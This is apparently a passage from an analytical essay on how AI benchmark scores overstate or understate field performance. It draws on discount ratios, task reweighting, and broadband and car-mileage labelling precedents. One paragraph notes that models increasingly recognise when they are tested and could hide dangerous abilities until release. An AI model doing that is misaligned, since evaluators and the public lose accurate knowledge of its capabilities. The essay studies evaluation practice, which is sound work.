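| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 games | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.59 | −59% | Harness, reasoning effort |
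| Five models, software repairs | about 58% | about 33% | 0.58 | 42% | Marker |
| GPT-5.5, freelance projects | 17.9% | 6.25% | 0.35 | 65% | Marker |
| Three models, naming an illness | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 0.36 | 64% | Users |
| Three models, choosing what to do | 56.3% | under 44.2% | 0.79 | 21% | Users |
| Three models, OWE-Bench engineering | 64 | 48 | 0.75 | 25% | Test cases |
| Epic's sepsis alarm | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.76–0.83 | 17–24% | Hospital and patients |
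| Household robots | 89.4% | 12.4% | None | None | Tasks and systems; both simulated |
| Claude as a shopkeeper | $2,218 | A loss | None | None | Model, stock and customers |
| AMIE, diagnosis | Matched or beat doctors | 90% on its list | None | None | Measure, cases and model |
| Claude Opus 5.5, FrontierCode | 54.6% | 45.5% | None | None | Tasks and marking criteria |

The median of the ten valid discounts is 26%, or 33% without the two ARC-AGI-3 rows. Neither figure estimates the discount for AI in general, because these are only the comparisons that somebody happened to make. Only the Epic row compares a developer's figure with the records of real customers, in this case 38,455 hospital stays.

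Epic's discount also depends on where the scale starts. The measure is the chance that the alarm gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An alarm that assigned scores at random would get 0.5, so it makes sense to count only the part above 0.5:

(0.63 − 0.5) ÷ (0.76 − 0.5) = 0.50

(0.63 − 0.5) ÷ (0.83 − 0.5) ≈ 0.39

The discount calculated from the same data is now 50–61% instead of 17–24%. A hospital should prefer the larger figure because a random alarm would be worthless to it.

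### Where the 37% came from

In 2026 the 37% figure spread through advice to companies buying AI agents. *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, a blog post from the business-services company Firstsource, calls it the central finding of a framework named CLEAR and traces it to production data from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other firms. The website Manthan gives it as 37 percentage points and credits "recent industry data". AI Tech Connect's *The four numbers that should organise every enterprise agent RFP this quarter* offers it as a guide to reading sales pitches.

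If an agent scores 40% in the laboratory, a 37% discount leaves about 25%, while subtracting 37 points leaves only 3%.

Mehta (2025) proposed CLEAR in *Beyond Accuracy* to judge business agents on cost, speed, accuracy, security and compliance, and reliability. Mehta ran six agents on 300 tasks but never measured a gap between laboratory and production. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the 37% figure to an AWS paper, and its reference list gives the wrong authors for that paper.

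*Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) compared a single agent with a team in which one agent hands out work to specialists. The test used 30 written scenarios in each of three business areas. Language models simulated the user and the tools' responses, and judged whether the agents had succeeded.

| Area | Single agent | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
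| Travel planning | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Software development | 53% | 90% | 37 points |

The 37-point figure is the largest of three differences between one agent and several, all measured in simulation. The team succeeded in 27 of 30 scenarios and the single agent in 16. With so few scenarios, chance could move the difference by about 20 points either way. The figure is also miscalculated as a discount, because a fall from 90% to 53% is a relative fall of 41%. Mehta evidently misread the figure, and it doesn't support a deployment discount of any size.

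Shu and colleagues asked people to judge 90 conversations from an earlier version of the team without seeing the automated grader's criteria or verdicts. People put the success rate at 93% for travel, 97% for mortgages and 73% for software, compared with the grader's 87%, 90% and 77%, which gives discounts of −7%, −8% and 5%. Each difference is only one or two conversations, so the grader was about right on average, whereas the AI judge of freelance work needed a discount of more than half.

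Mehta's own evidence about production is a set of forecasts. Fifteen people who lead AI projects in companies rated whether agents' work was ready to deploy. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 with the CLEAR score and at 0.41 with accuracy alone. This suggests that such people care about cost and reliability, but nobody deployed the agents to test the ratings.

Mehta also cites a customer-service benchmark on which agents succeeded 60% of the time in a single run, but only 25% of the time when success meant eight runs in a row. That would be a discount of 58% with no change of model, task or place. (Independent runs would have done far worse, because 0.6⁸ is under 2%. The agents must have been reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others.)

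### Expected and realised gains

Lobentanzer's February 2026 review examines a related gap, between the benefit people expect from AI and the benefit they get. It covers programming, medical note-taking and software that helps doctors make decisions. The table gives its main comparisons.

| Use | Expected | Realised | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers, own projects | 24% less time | 19% more time | Yes |
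| Programmers, one set task | About 35% gain, by their own estimate | 56% faster | Roughly |
| DAX, note-taking software | 5 minutes saved per appointment | 46 seconds less documentation per patient | No |
| Epic's sepsis alarm | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Watson for Oncology, agreement with doctors | 96%, lung cancer | 48.9%, colon cancer | No |

The two note-taking figures measure different things, so the sixfold gap between them does not show that the seller exaggerated sixfold. Before using DAX, the doctors in that study spent 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation, so a five-minute saving would have eliminated nearly all of it. The seller's figure must cover more of the appointment than the notes. A randomised trial with 238 doctors is better evidence, and it found no significant effect of DAX on time spent in notes.

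The same trial tested a rival product, Nabla, which reduced that time by 9.5%. Doctors in the trial used the software in only 30–34% of visits. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, it must have saved roughly 30% where doctors used it. A forecast for a whole hospital therefore has to include how often staff will use the product, which accuracy tests can't measure.

Lobentanzer concludes that expectations are systematically too high. The review doesn't establish this, because it gives no method for finding or choosing studies, so a reader can't tell how many with better results it left out. In one study it does include, programmers with a set task gained more than they thought, which is evidence against the conclusion. The trial of experienced programmers used early 2025 tools, and METR's later estimates lean towards a time saving.

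An expected gain also differs from a laboratory result, because a sales claim or a programmer's guess can be wrong even if the benchmark score behind it was sound. Of the review's five comparisons, only the one for Epic's alarm gives a discount on a developer's test result, and that alarm is not an agent, although the review's title refers to agents.

### Why an average score misleads

A score can also mislead even when nothing about the product has changed, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others that look similar. The economist Joshua Gans models this unevenness in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), where he compares what a system knows to the pylons of a bridge. A task is safe if it lies close to a pylon and risky if it lies in the middle of a long span.

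If the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Someone who would accept an average of up to 6 metres might mistakenly approve the bridge based on the inspector's figure of 5.

In the full model, the system's known points lie at random along a line, averaging λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but a task chosen at random falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected squared error in a gap of length X is X/6, so users experience an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) expected in a gap of average length. Doubling λ halves both errors, so in this model a more capable system fails less often, but its test remains just as misleading because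 the ratio between the errors is still two.

Neither the factor of two nor the 37% is a universal discount. The factor of two depends on random gaps and on an evaluator who weights every gap equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would not have this bias.

A retitled version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), has a more general result. An organisation loses more than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it uses most are those the system handles worst. For a fixed list of task types, simple arithmetic gives the difference:

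Field loss − benchmark loss = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × ℓᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of task type i in the organisation's work, bᵢ is its share in the benchmark, and ℓᵢ is the system's average loss on those tasks. The result is negative for an organisation that mostly does tasks the system is good at.

A hypothetical system scores 100% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. Easy tasks make up two-thirds of the benchmark, one-quarter of one firm's work and nine-tenths of another's.

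Benchmark: ⅔ × 100% + ⅓ × 40% = 80%

First firm: ¼ × 100% + ¾ × 40% = 55%

Second firm: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 40% = 94%

The first firm needs a discount of 31% and the second a discount of about −18%, for the same product on the same day.

Now suppose a new version gets 70% on hard tasks. The benchmark score rises by 10 points to 90%, but the first firm's success rate rises by 22.5 points to 77.5%. Its discount falls from 31% to 14%. If the firm applied the old discount to the new score, it would expect a success rate of only 62%.

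Reweighting is therefore much better than a standard discount if the developer publishes scores by task type, as Gans recommends. A firm that can recognise easy tasks in advance may do better still by giving the system only those. The firm would then automate only a quarter of its work, but with no failures. But reweighting can't correct for a different harness or careless users, and it assumes that the firm's hard tasks resemble the benchmark's.

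Real differences between task types can be larger than in this example. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. An Ethiopian user would need to discount the American figure by 85%.

### What benchmarks leave out

The tasks in AI benchmarks are a poor sample of the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. A language model did the matching, and human checkers agreed with it about 90% of the time.

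Most of the benchmark tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of managers' work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, finding information and working with computers. They largely left out dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

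This means that a law firm often has no relevant score to reweight, like the firm whose invoice program had never been tested on handwriting. It doesn't prove that agents are bad at legal work. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. If such tasks are also easier for agents, scores will tend to overstate how well agents do on other work, but the counts alone aren't enough to establish that.

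Surveys can provide better weights. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey to measure how much workers use generative AI for particular tasks. The results describe tasks people already do with AI, which are probably easier for AI than their work as a whole, since people tend to stop using a tool where it fails. A firm planning to automate a new kind of work would need to count its own tasks.

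Failures also matter more on some tasks than on others. *The Benchmark Trap*, a forum post, points out that benchmarks usually count all errors equally, whereas a business cares about money, deadlines and the decisions that depend on an answer. Suppose that in the firm where a quarter of the tasks are easy, each hard task is worth five times as much as an easy one. The system still completes 55% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 44% of the total value.

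### The case for a standard discount

A buyer with only a laboratory score could apply a standard discount in seconds, and a seller couldn't negotiate a smaller one by commissioning a flattering study. In most of the valid pairs in the first table, the laboratory score also needs some reduction, so a rough discount might be better than taking every score at face value. Signal Census, a website that covers AI agents, recommends subtracting 20 points from the published scores of agents that use web browsers, so a score of 75% would become 55%.

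The rule fails at low scores. It would halve a score of 40% and make a score of 15% negative. A percentage discount avoids negative success rates, but it still can't predict improvements, such as those from the better harnesses on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers can also game a fixed discount. If a developer raises its score by 10 points by training on the test answers, it keeps all 10 after a flat subtraction and 6.3 after a 37% discount. A company that carefully tests its shipped product on customers' tasks gets the same discount as one that tests an unreleased model with an enormous computing budget. A standard discount would therefore give companies less reason to run realistic tests, which is a serious objection to making it official.

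Applying one discount to all systems would be dangerous in safety work. If a model helps with 40% of the steps in an attack during testing, an assessor shouldn't lower that figure to 25% because office software often falls short of buyers' expectations. An attacker may find a better harness than the assessor did. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing the test format can shift measured safety by about 5–20 percentage points. The direction of the shift differs between safety and capability, and a test in one format does not reveal its size.

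Any fixed figure would also go out of date. On ARC-AGI-1, the discount from o3's record fell from 39% to −3% within a year as better products arrived. Benchmarks themselves wear out too. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a question separates leading systems:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

A test question reveals the most about which leading system is better when its difficulty matches those systems' ability. It reveals little if nearly every system can answer it, or if developers or models have already learned it, for example because it leaked into training data.

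Esposito and Zhang add up these values, weighted by importance, to get the benchmark's validity, B. The random part of a score's variance is proportional to 1/B², so it quadruples when B halves. Leaked questions also push scores up. A ratio measured when a benchmark was new may therefore be wrong two years later, even if customers' work hasn't changed.

### Counting one fault twice

A more careful buyer might replace the standard discount with several specific ones, for the model version, the marker, the users and the unfamiliar cases. Multiplying four ratios from the first table gives

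0.61 × 0.58 × 0.36 × 0.75 ≈ 0.10

Applying all the studies' ratios together would turn a laboratory score of 90% into about 9%. This calculation is unsound partly because the ratios come from different models and tasks. It could fail even if every study had used the same system, because the same fault can show up in several studies and be counted more than once.

Suppose an automated grader passes 80 of an agent's repairs. Maintainers then reject 32 of them, 20 for breaking another part of the program and 12 for poor style. That leaves 48, a ratio of 0.6. Separately, engineers run the same 80 repairs on unfamiliar inputs and 20 fail, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying the ratios predicts that

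80 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 36

repairs are usable. If the 20 that failed on unfamiliar inputs are the same 20 that broke the program, however, the true number is 48. The multiplication has removed some of the bad repairs twice.

| Overlap between the two sets of failures | Usable repairs | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 are among the 32 | 48 | 0.60 |
| The amount expected by chance | 36 | 0.45 |
| None | 28 | 0.35 |

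Multiplication can therefore be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. To be correct, the second ratio has to come from the repairs that survived the first check:

Overall ratio = P(accepted) × P(works on unfamiliar inputs, given accepted)

With complete overlap, the last term is 1, so unfamiliar inputs cause no further loss. Overlap was complete for both ratios from the UK medical experiment.

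Overlap is likely in practice. Maintainers rejected some AI-written repairs because the repairs broke code elsewhere, a problem that a wider set of tests might also have caught. A patient's incomplete message is both a user's omission and an unfamiliar input for a model developed on complete descriptions. A study of users and a study of unusual inputs would each attribute any resulting failure to a different cause.

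### An evaluation gap without a number

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues argue that laboratory tests often overstate how useful AI is in practice. They propose no percentage for the discount. One reason they give is that benefits depend on the task and the user's skill. They also cite evidence that a model's accuracy alone poorly predicts how well people perform with it.

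They allow for error in both directions, since a poor score can't prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability. They also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could hide such abilities until after release. Their evidence predates December 2025, but the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 strengthen the point that tests can understate ability.

The best argument against discounting is that products soon exceed laboratory scores, as companies cut costs, engineers improve harnesses, and users learn which jobs to hand over. On this view, the o3 discount was a delay of at most a year, and the standard scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low because features already on sale weren't switched on. Field results can also be good. Lobentanzer cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose productivity rose by an average of 15% with an AI assistant, with the largest gains among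 the less experienced.

This argument is strong for someone forecasting what products will be able to do next year, and a 37% discount would probably make that forecast less accurate. The argument is much weaker for a buyer who has to decide now. It also hardly applies to losses between the model and the user, like those in the UK medical experiment.

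## How should a laboratory result be reported to people who will rely on it?

A report should give a laboratory result alongside a range of results from ordinary users, and describe the conditions under which each was measured. A single discounted score, though easier to read, hides the differences between users and can mislead anyone who needs to know the most a system can do. Regulators have faced similar problems with broadband and cars, where many customers could not match the published figures.

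### From "up to" to "average"

Two committees, CAP and BCAP, write the UK's advertising codes, and the Advertising Standards Authority enforces them. From April 2012, the committees' guidance let a broadband company advertise "up to" a given speed if at least 10% of its customers could get it, so as many as 90% might get less. Since 23 May 2018, the committees have recommended advertising an "average" speed that at least half of customers can get between 8 and 10 pm, when the network is busiest.

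The committees acted partly on ASA research, which found that most consumers expected a speed at or near the advertised one and that many of them were unlikely to get it. All 16 responses to the consultation, including those from major broadband companies, supported a change.

CAP and BCAP also considered a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile of customers' speeds. They rejected it because people might mistake it for the range they would get individually, and because the research showed that people overestimate where in a range they will fall. They also thought a single number was easier to compare on a billboard. These are reasonable objections to reporting AI results as ranges, but they are weaker for a firm choosing software, which has time to work out where in the range it is likely to fall.

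The new guidance quickly changed the adverts. Engadget's *New rules are killing deceptive broadband ads in the UK* (2018) reported that the advertised speed of the cheapest packages fell from "up to 17" Mbit/s to 10 or 11, a drop of about 41%. Advertised speeds fell by 15% across the 12 biggest providers' packages of up to 100 Mbit/s. Virgin Media raised its figures, while TalkTalk stopped advertising speeds. A strict rule for AI scores might similarly lead some companies to publish fewer.

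ISPreview's *Cheapest Advertised Broadband Speeds 41% Slower Since ASA Ruling* (2018) stressed that the connections themselves were no faster or slower than before. The claims moved closer to the typical customer's experience because the guidance changed which customer they described. The time of day probably mattered less, since the communications regulator Ofcom found in 2022 that speeds between 8 and 10 pm averaged only 6% below average maximum speeds.

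The guidance is not compulsory, but if a company advertises a different figure and someone complains, the company has to show the ASA that the figure is unlikely to mislead. The 50% standard remains in current ASA advice.

### A fixed discount for cars

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires new cars to carry a label that estimates their fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg). The estimates come from laboratory tests in which the car runs on rollers. By the early 1980s, many drivers were getting less than the tests predicted, so the agency introduced a standard discount. EPA's *Fuel Economy of Motor Vehicles; Revisions To Improve Fuel Economy Labeling* (1984) set these formulas for cars from the 1985 model year:

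City label = 0.90 × city test result

Highway label = 0.78 × highway test result

With EPA's reductions, a car that achieved 30 mpg in the highway test would get a label of about 23 mpg. EPA had over 40,000 data points on cars in use to support the reductions. At the request of the White House budget office, it also required the label to give a range covering about 75% of drivers, roughly 15% either side of the estimate, or 19 to 27 mpg for this car.

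Volkswagen objected that its cars lost less than average on the road. EPA accepted that this was possible but lacked the data to set a separate discount for each technology. It also feared that such discounts would go out of date so fast that they might be no better than a uniform one. With a separate discount for each manufacturer, a company with a good record could also change its practices and keep the favourable treatment.

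The uniform discount stayed in place for more than 20 years, while driving changed. The highway test never exceeded about 60 mph, but by 2006 drivers covered about 28% of their miles at higher speeds. Both tests ran at 75°F with the air conditioning off. EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006) replaced the uniform discount with a calculation from five tests, which added fast driving, hot weather with air conditioning, and cold weather. It still applied a 9.5% reduction for hills, wind and other conditions the laboratory could not reproduce.

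City estimates fell by about 12% on average, and by 20–30% for some of the most efficient cars, including hybrids. Combining these changes with the old 10% reduction gives the total discount from the city test:

Average: 1 − (0.90 × 0.88) ≈ 21%

Hardest-hit cars: 1 − (0.90 × 0.70) = 37%

(The match with the misread 37% for AI agents is a coincidence.) The old label had therefore overstated fuel economy for most cars, and by the largest margin for hybrids, which made it a poor guide for choosing between a hybrid and an ordinary car.

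The new labels were closer to other measurements. *A Comparison of Consumer Reports' Passenger Vehicle Average MPG Estimates* (Saccucci, Romm and colleagues, 2016) compared the labels with the magazine's own tests. On average, the labels were 10.3% too high for models from 2000 to 2006 and 3.1% too high for models from 2009 to 2016. The table gives the averages for the later models, including what owners reported in a survey.

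| Engine | Magazine's tests | Label | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 23.4 mpg | 24.1 mpg | 24.4 mpg |
| Hybrid | 36.2 mpg | 39.4 mpg | 40.8 mpg |
| Diesel | 31.2 mpg | 30.5 mpg | 36.1 mpg |
| All | 25.4 mpg | 26.2 mpg | 26.0 mpg |

In the magazine's tests, hybrid labels were still 9.1% too high, but hybrid owners reported slightly better mileage than the label. Neither result is decisive, because the magazine tested cars on a track and one stretch of highway, in dry weather with the air conditioning off, and the owners were subscribers who reported their own mileage. However, the average for all cars was close to the label in both sources.

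### What carries over to AI

A fixed discount would go out of date much faster for AI than for cars. EPA plans to review its method every several years, perhaps every five, but the discount on o3's record disappeared within a year. EPA's rule for design changes is a better precedent. From 1986, a manufacturer that made certain changes to a car, such as adding a heavier version, had to recalculate its mileage estimate and replace the label if the estimate fell by 1 mpg or more. An AI company could similarly repeat its tests whenever it changes the model version, the harness or the default reasoning effort.

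The variety of users' work is harder to account for. Two figures, one for the city and one for the highway, cover most driving, and drivers know roughly how much they do of each. General Motors argued that a single number was enough because the unadjusted city result matched average gas mileage across all driving. EPA agreed that the two matched but called it a coincidence, which changes in cars or driving habits could end. A benchmark score that happens to equal a product's success rate in the field could likewise stop matching it if the product or its users' work changed.

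EPA refused to replace laboratory tests of cars with field results alone, because drivers, routes and weather vary too much for a fair comparison, and nobody could check a manufacturer's figure by repeating the test. The same reasoning applies to AI. OWE-Bench showed that a test can rank models well even when its scores are too high, so a buyer can use a repeatable test to choose a product and field evidence to plan how to use it.

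Repeatable tests also encourage companies to optimise for them. The EPA found that car makers had often designed emission controls for the conditions of the city test and neglected other kinds of driving. Training a model on benchmark questions has a similar effect, which is a good reason to keep some test cases hidden.

Field results need context as well. EPA pointed out that drivers' mileage figures can show whether its estimates are wrong, but that it can't tell how to correct them without knowing how those people drive. If an AI company reports only that customers succeed 50% of the time, readers can't tell whether the tasks were hard, the settings were poor or the users gave up early.

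### Buyers and safety assessors

A buyer needs to know how a product typically performs, while someone assessing dangerous capabilities needs to know how well it could perform with skilled users. Suppose a product called Larkspur searches software for security flaws. The company's best testers, using a purpose-built harness and ten attempts at each flaw, find 60% of the flaws in a benchmark. Engineers at customer firms, using the version on sale, find 24% of the known flaws in their own software.

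If the company publishes only the 60%, a firm may expect Larkspur to catch 60 flaws in every 100 and so cut its other checks. It would catch 24. If the company publishes only the 24%, a safety assessor will underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model. The difference matters more because an attacker may need only one flaw, while the firm has to find them all. The table assumes a program with five flaws and an equal, independent chance of finding each.

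| Chance of finding each flaw | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 75% | 0.08% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |

The assessor would expect a quarter of such programs to survive an attack based on the field figure, but only about one in a hundred based on the result with the testers' harness. The assessor should also allow for an attacker who does better than the 60% these testers achieved. Discounting that figure for clumsy use would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

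Some developers already take precautions against dangerous capabilities that tests have not confirmed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In the later laboratory trial, AI gave novices no significant help. This suggests that novices' lack of skill in using AI can greatly reduce the danger they pose, but the trial did not test newer models or skilled people.

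Assuming the worst may lead a company to delay a useful product or restrict it for everyone, and if tests can never rule out a danger, their results stop helping anyone decide. An assessor therefore needs evidence about how many people would have the skill and patience to use the system's full capability. The assessor should use that evidence in a separate estimate of how likely an attack is, because if the capability score is lowered to allow for it, readers can no longer tell how much a skilled attacker could do.

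### Labels already in use

ARC Prize labels each ARC-AGI-3 score with the harness that produced it. Without the label, a reader could badly misjudge GPT-6 Astra, whose best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other.

Each score also appears with its reasoning effort and cost. An employer could not infer the cost from the score alone. Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore cost about 19 times as much as a person who completed every game.

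Gans wants developers to publish scores by kind of task. To use them, an organisation first has to work out its own mix of tasks. A law firm could classify a few hundred recent jobs in a day or two, and the staff time would cost much less than buying the wrong system.

User trials can measure what task scores leave out, but their timing matters. The Boston clinic tried AMIE under a doctor's supervision before any general release, which was sensible because nobody knew how real patients would respond. Trials after release can include more users and rarer problems, but by then it may be hard to find people willing to work without the product, as METR found with programmers. A company that wants to measure uplift should therefore record how long its staff take to do tasks, and how well they do them, before they come to depend on AI.

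Revisions to published figures should also be public. The EPA keeps a public page, *Fuel Economy Label Updates*, with sections for BMW, Ford, Hyundai and other manufacturers. An AI company could keep a similar record of revised scores, with the old figure and the reason for each change, so that buyers can tell whether the product improved or only the test changed.

### What the law requires

American law prohibits deceptive claims about AI accuracy but has no general formula for such claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced this prohibition against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed that its detector was over 98% accurate on all types of text. The FTC alleged that the model behind it had been trained to classify only academic writing,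 while customers submitted marketing material. In testing, the model was about 53% accurate on non-academic text.

The ratio of these figures gives a discount of 46%, but that understates the problem. If half the texts in a test are AI-written, a person guessing at random will get 50% right. Counting only the part above 50%, as with Epic's sepsis alarm, leaves

(53 − 50) ÷ (98 − 50) ≈ 0.06

or a discount of 94%. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 98% might have been a fair claim about student essays, but Workado's advertising applied it to work the model had not learned to do.

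Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent, reliable and sufficiently recent evidence. It also has to post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. The posting requirement is the most useful part for buyers, because it lets them check whether the test resembled their own work before they pay.

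What counts as enough evidence is still unsettled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected that companies would probably have to provide information about how they trained and tested the model. The FTC has also withdrawn from some AI cases. It set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing service could generate customer reviews, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But that case concerned what customers might do with the service, not a claim about its accuracy. The FTC has since settled with Air AI over charges that included misrepresenting how well its products performed.

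The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what companies must disclose. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state its accuracy and the measures used to calculate it (European Commission, *Article 15*). An explanatory passage of the Act urges companies to present this information clearly and without misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

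These duties have not started yet. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify whether the declared figure should come from a benchmark or from customers. It leaves the European Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks and measurement methods. A company could therefore declare a laboratory score accurately and still leave buyers with little idea of what to expect.

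### A report on an invented result

A useful report on Larkspur could fit on one page. All the figures below are invented. In the laboratory test, an automated grader counts a flaw as found if Larkspur's example attack triggers it. Engineers then read the same output and accept it only if it is clear enough to guide a repair. In the field trial, three firms restored old versions of their software, each with 100 flaws that they had since repaired. Engineers who had not worked on those repairs then used Larkspur to search for the flaws.

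| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Larkspur 2.1, as sold from 3 November 2026 |
| Laboratory test | 200 flaws: 100 memory errors and 100 permission errors |
| Configuration on sale | Medium effort, product's harness, one attempt, $4 per flaw searched for |
| Automated grader | 40% (memory errors 56%, permission errors 24%) |
| Engineers' verdict on the same output | 30% (memory errors 46%, permission errors 14%) |
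| Laboratory ceiling, automated grader | 60%: maximum effort, purpose-built harness, ten attempts, $95 per flaw searched for |
| Field trial, engineers' verdict | 15%, 24% and 33% at three firms |
| False alarms in the field | Three for every flaw found |
| Not measured | Uplift over engineers working alone; results after release |
| Next test | When the version, harness or default effort changes, and by May 2027 at the latest |

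An assessor deciding whether to sell Larkspur to anonymous customers would start from the 60% and allow for attackers who do better. A buyer would start from the engineers' 30%, because the field trial used the same marking standard. Relative to that 30%, the three firms' results give discounts of 50%, 20% and −10%.

The firms' results differ mostly because Larkspur is much better at finding memory errors than permission errors, and the firms had different shares of each. The expected figures below are based on the engineers' laboratory verdicts, reweighted to match each firm's mix of errors.

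| Firm | Memory errors | Expected | Found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 15% | 0.74 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 24% | 0.80 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 33% | 0.83 |

After reweighting, all three firms still found fewer flaws than expected. The shortfall was about a fifth to a quarter, and slightly smaller at firm C. It could come from unfamiliar code or from the way the firms' engineers used the tool, and the trial can't separate these causes. The trial also can't show whether Larkspur finds flaws that engineers would miss, because the firms had already found every flaw in the trial without it.

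Now suppose a fourth firm knows that 70% of its past flaws were memory errors. Its expected result in the laboratory would be

0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 14% ≈ 36%

Multiplying by the other firms' ratios gives 27–30%. That range is too narrow because each firm tested only 100 flaws, so chance alone could have moved its result by seven to nine points either way. The fourth firm should plan for roughly 20–40%. A 37% discount on the 60% ceiling would have given it a single figure of 38%, higher than any of the three firms achieved.
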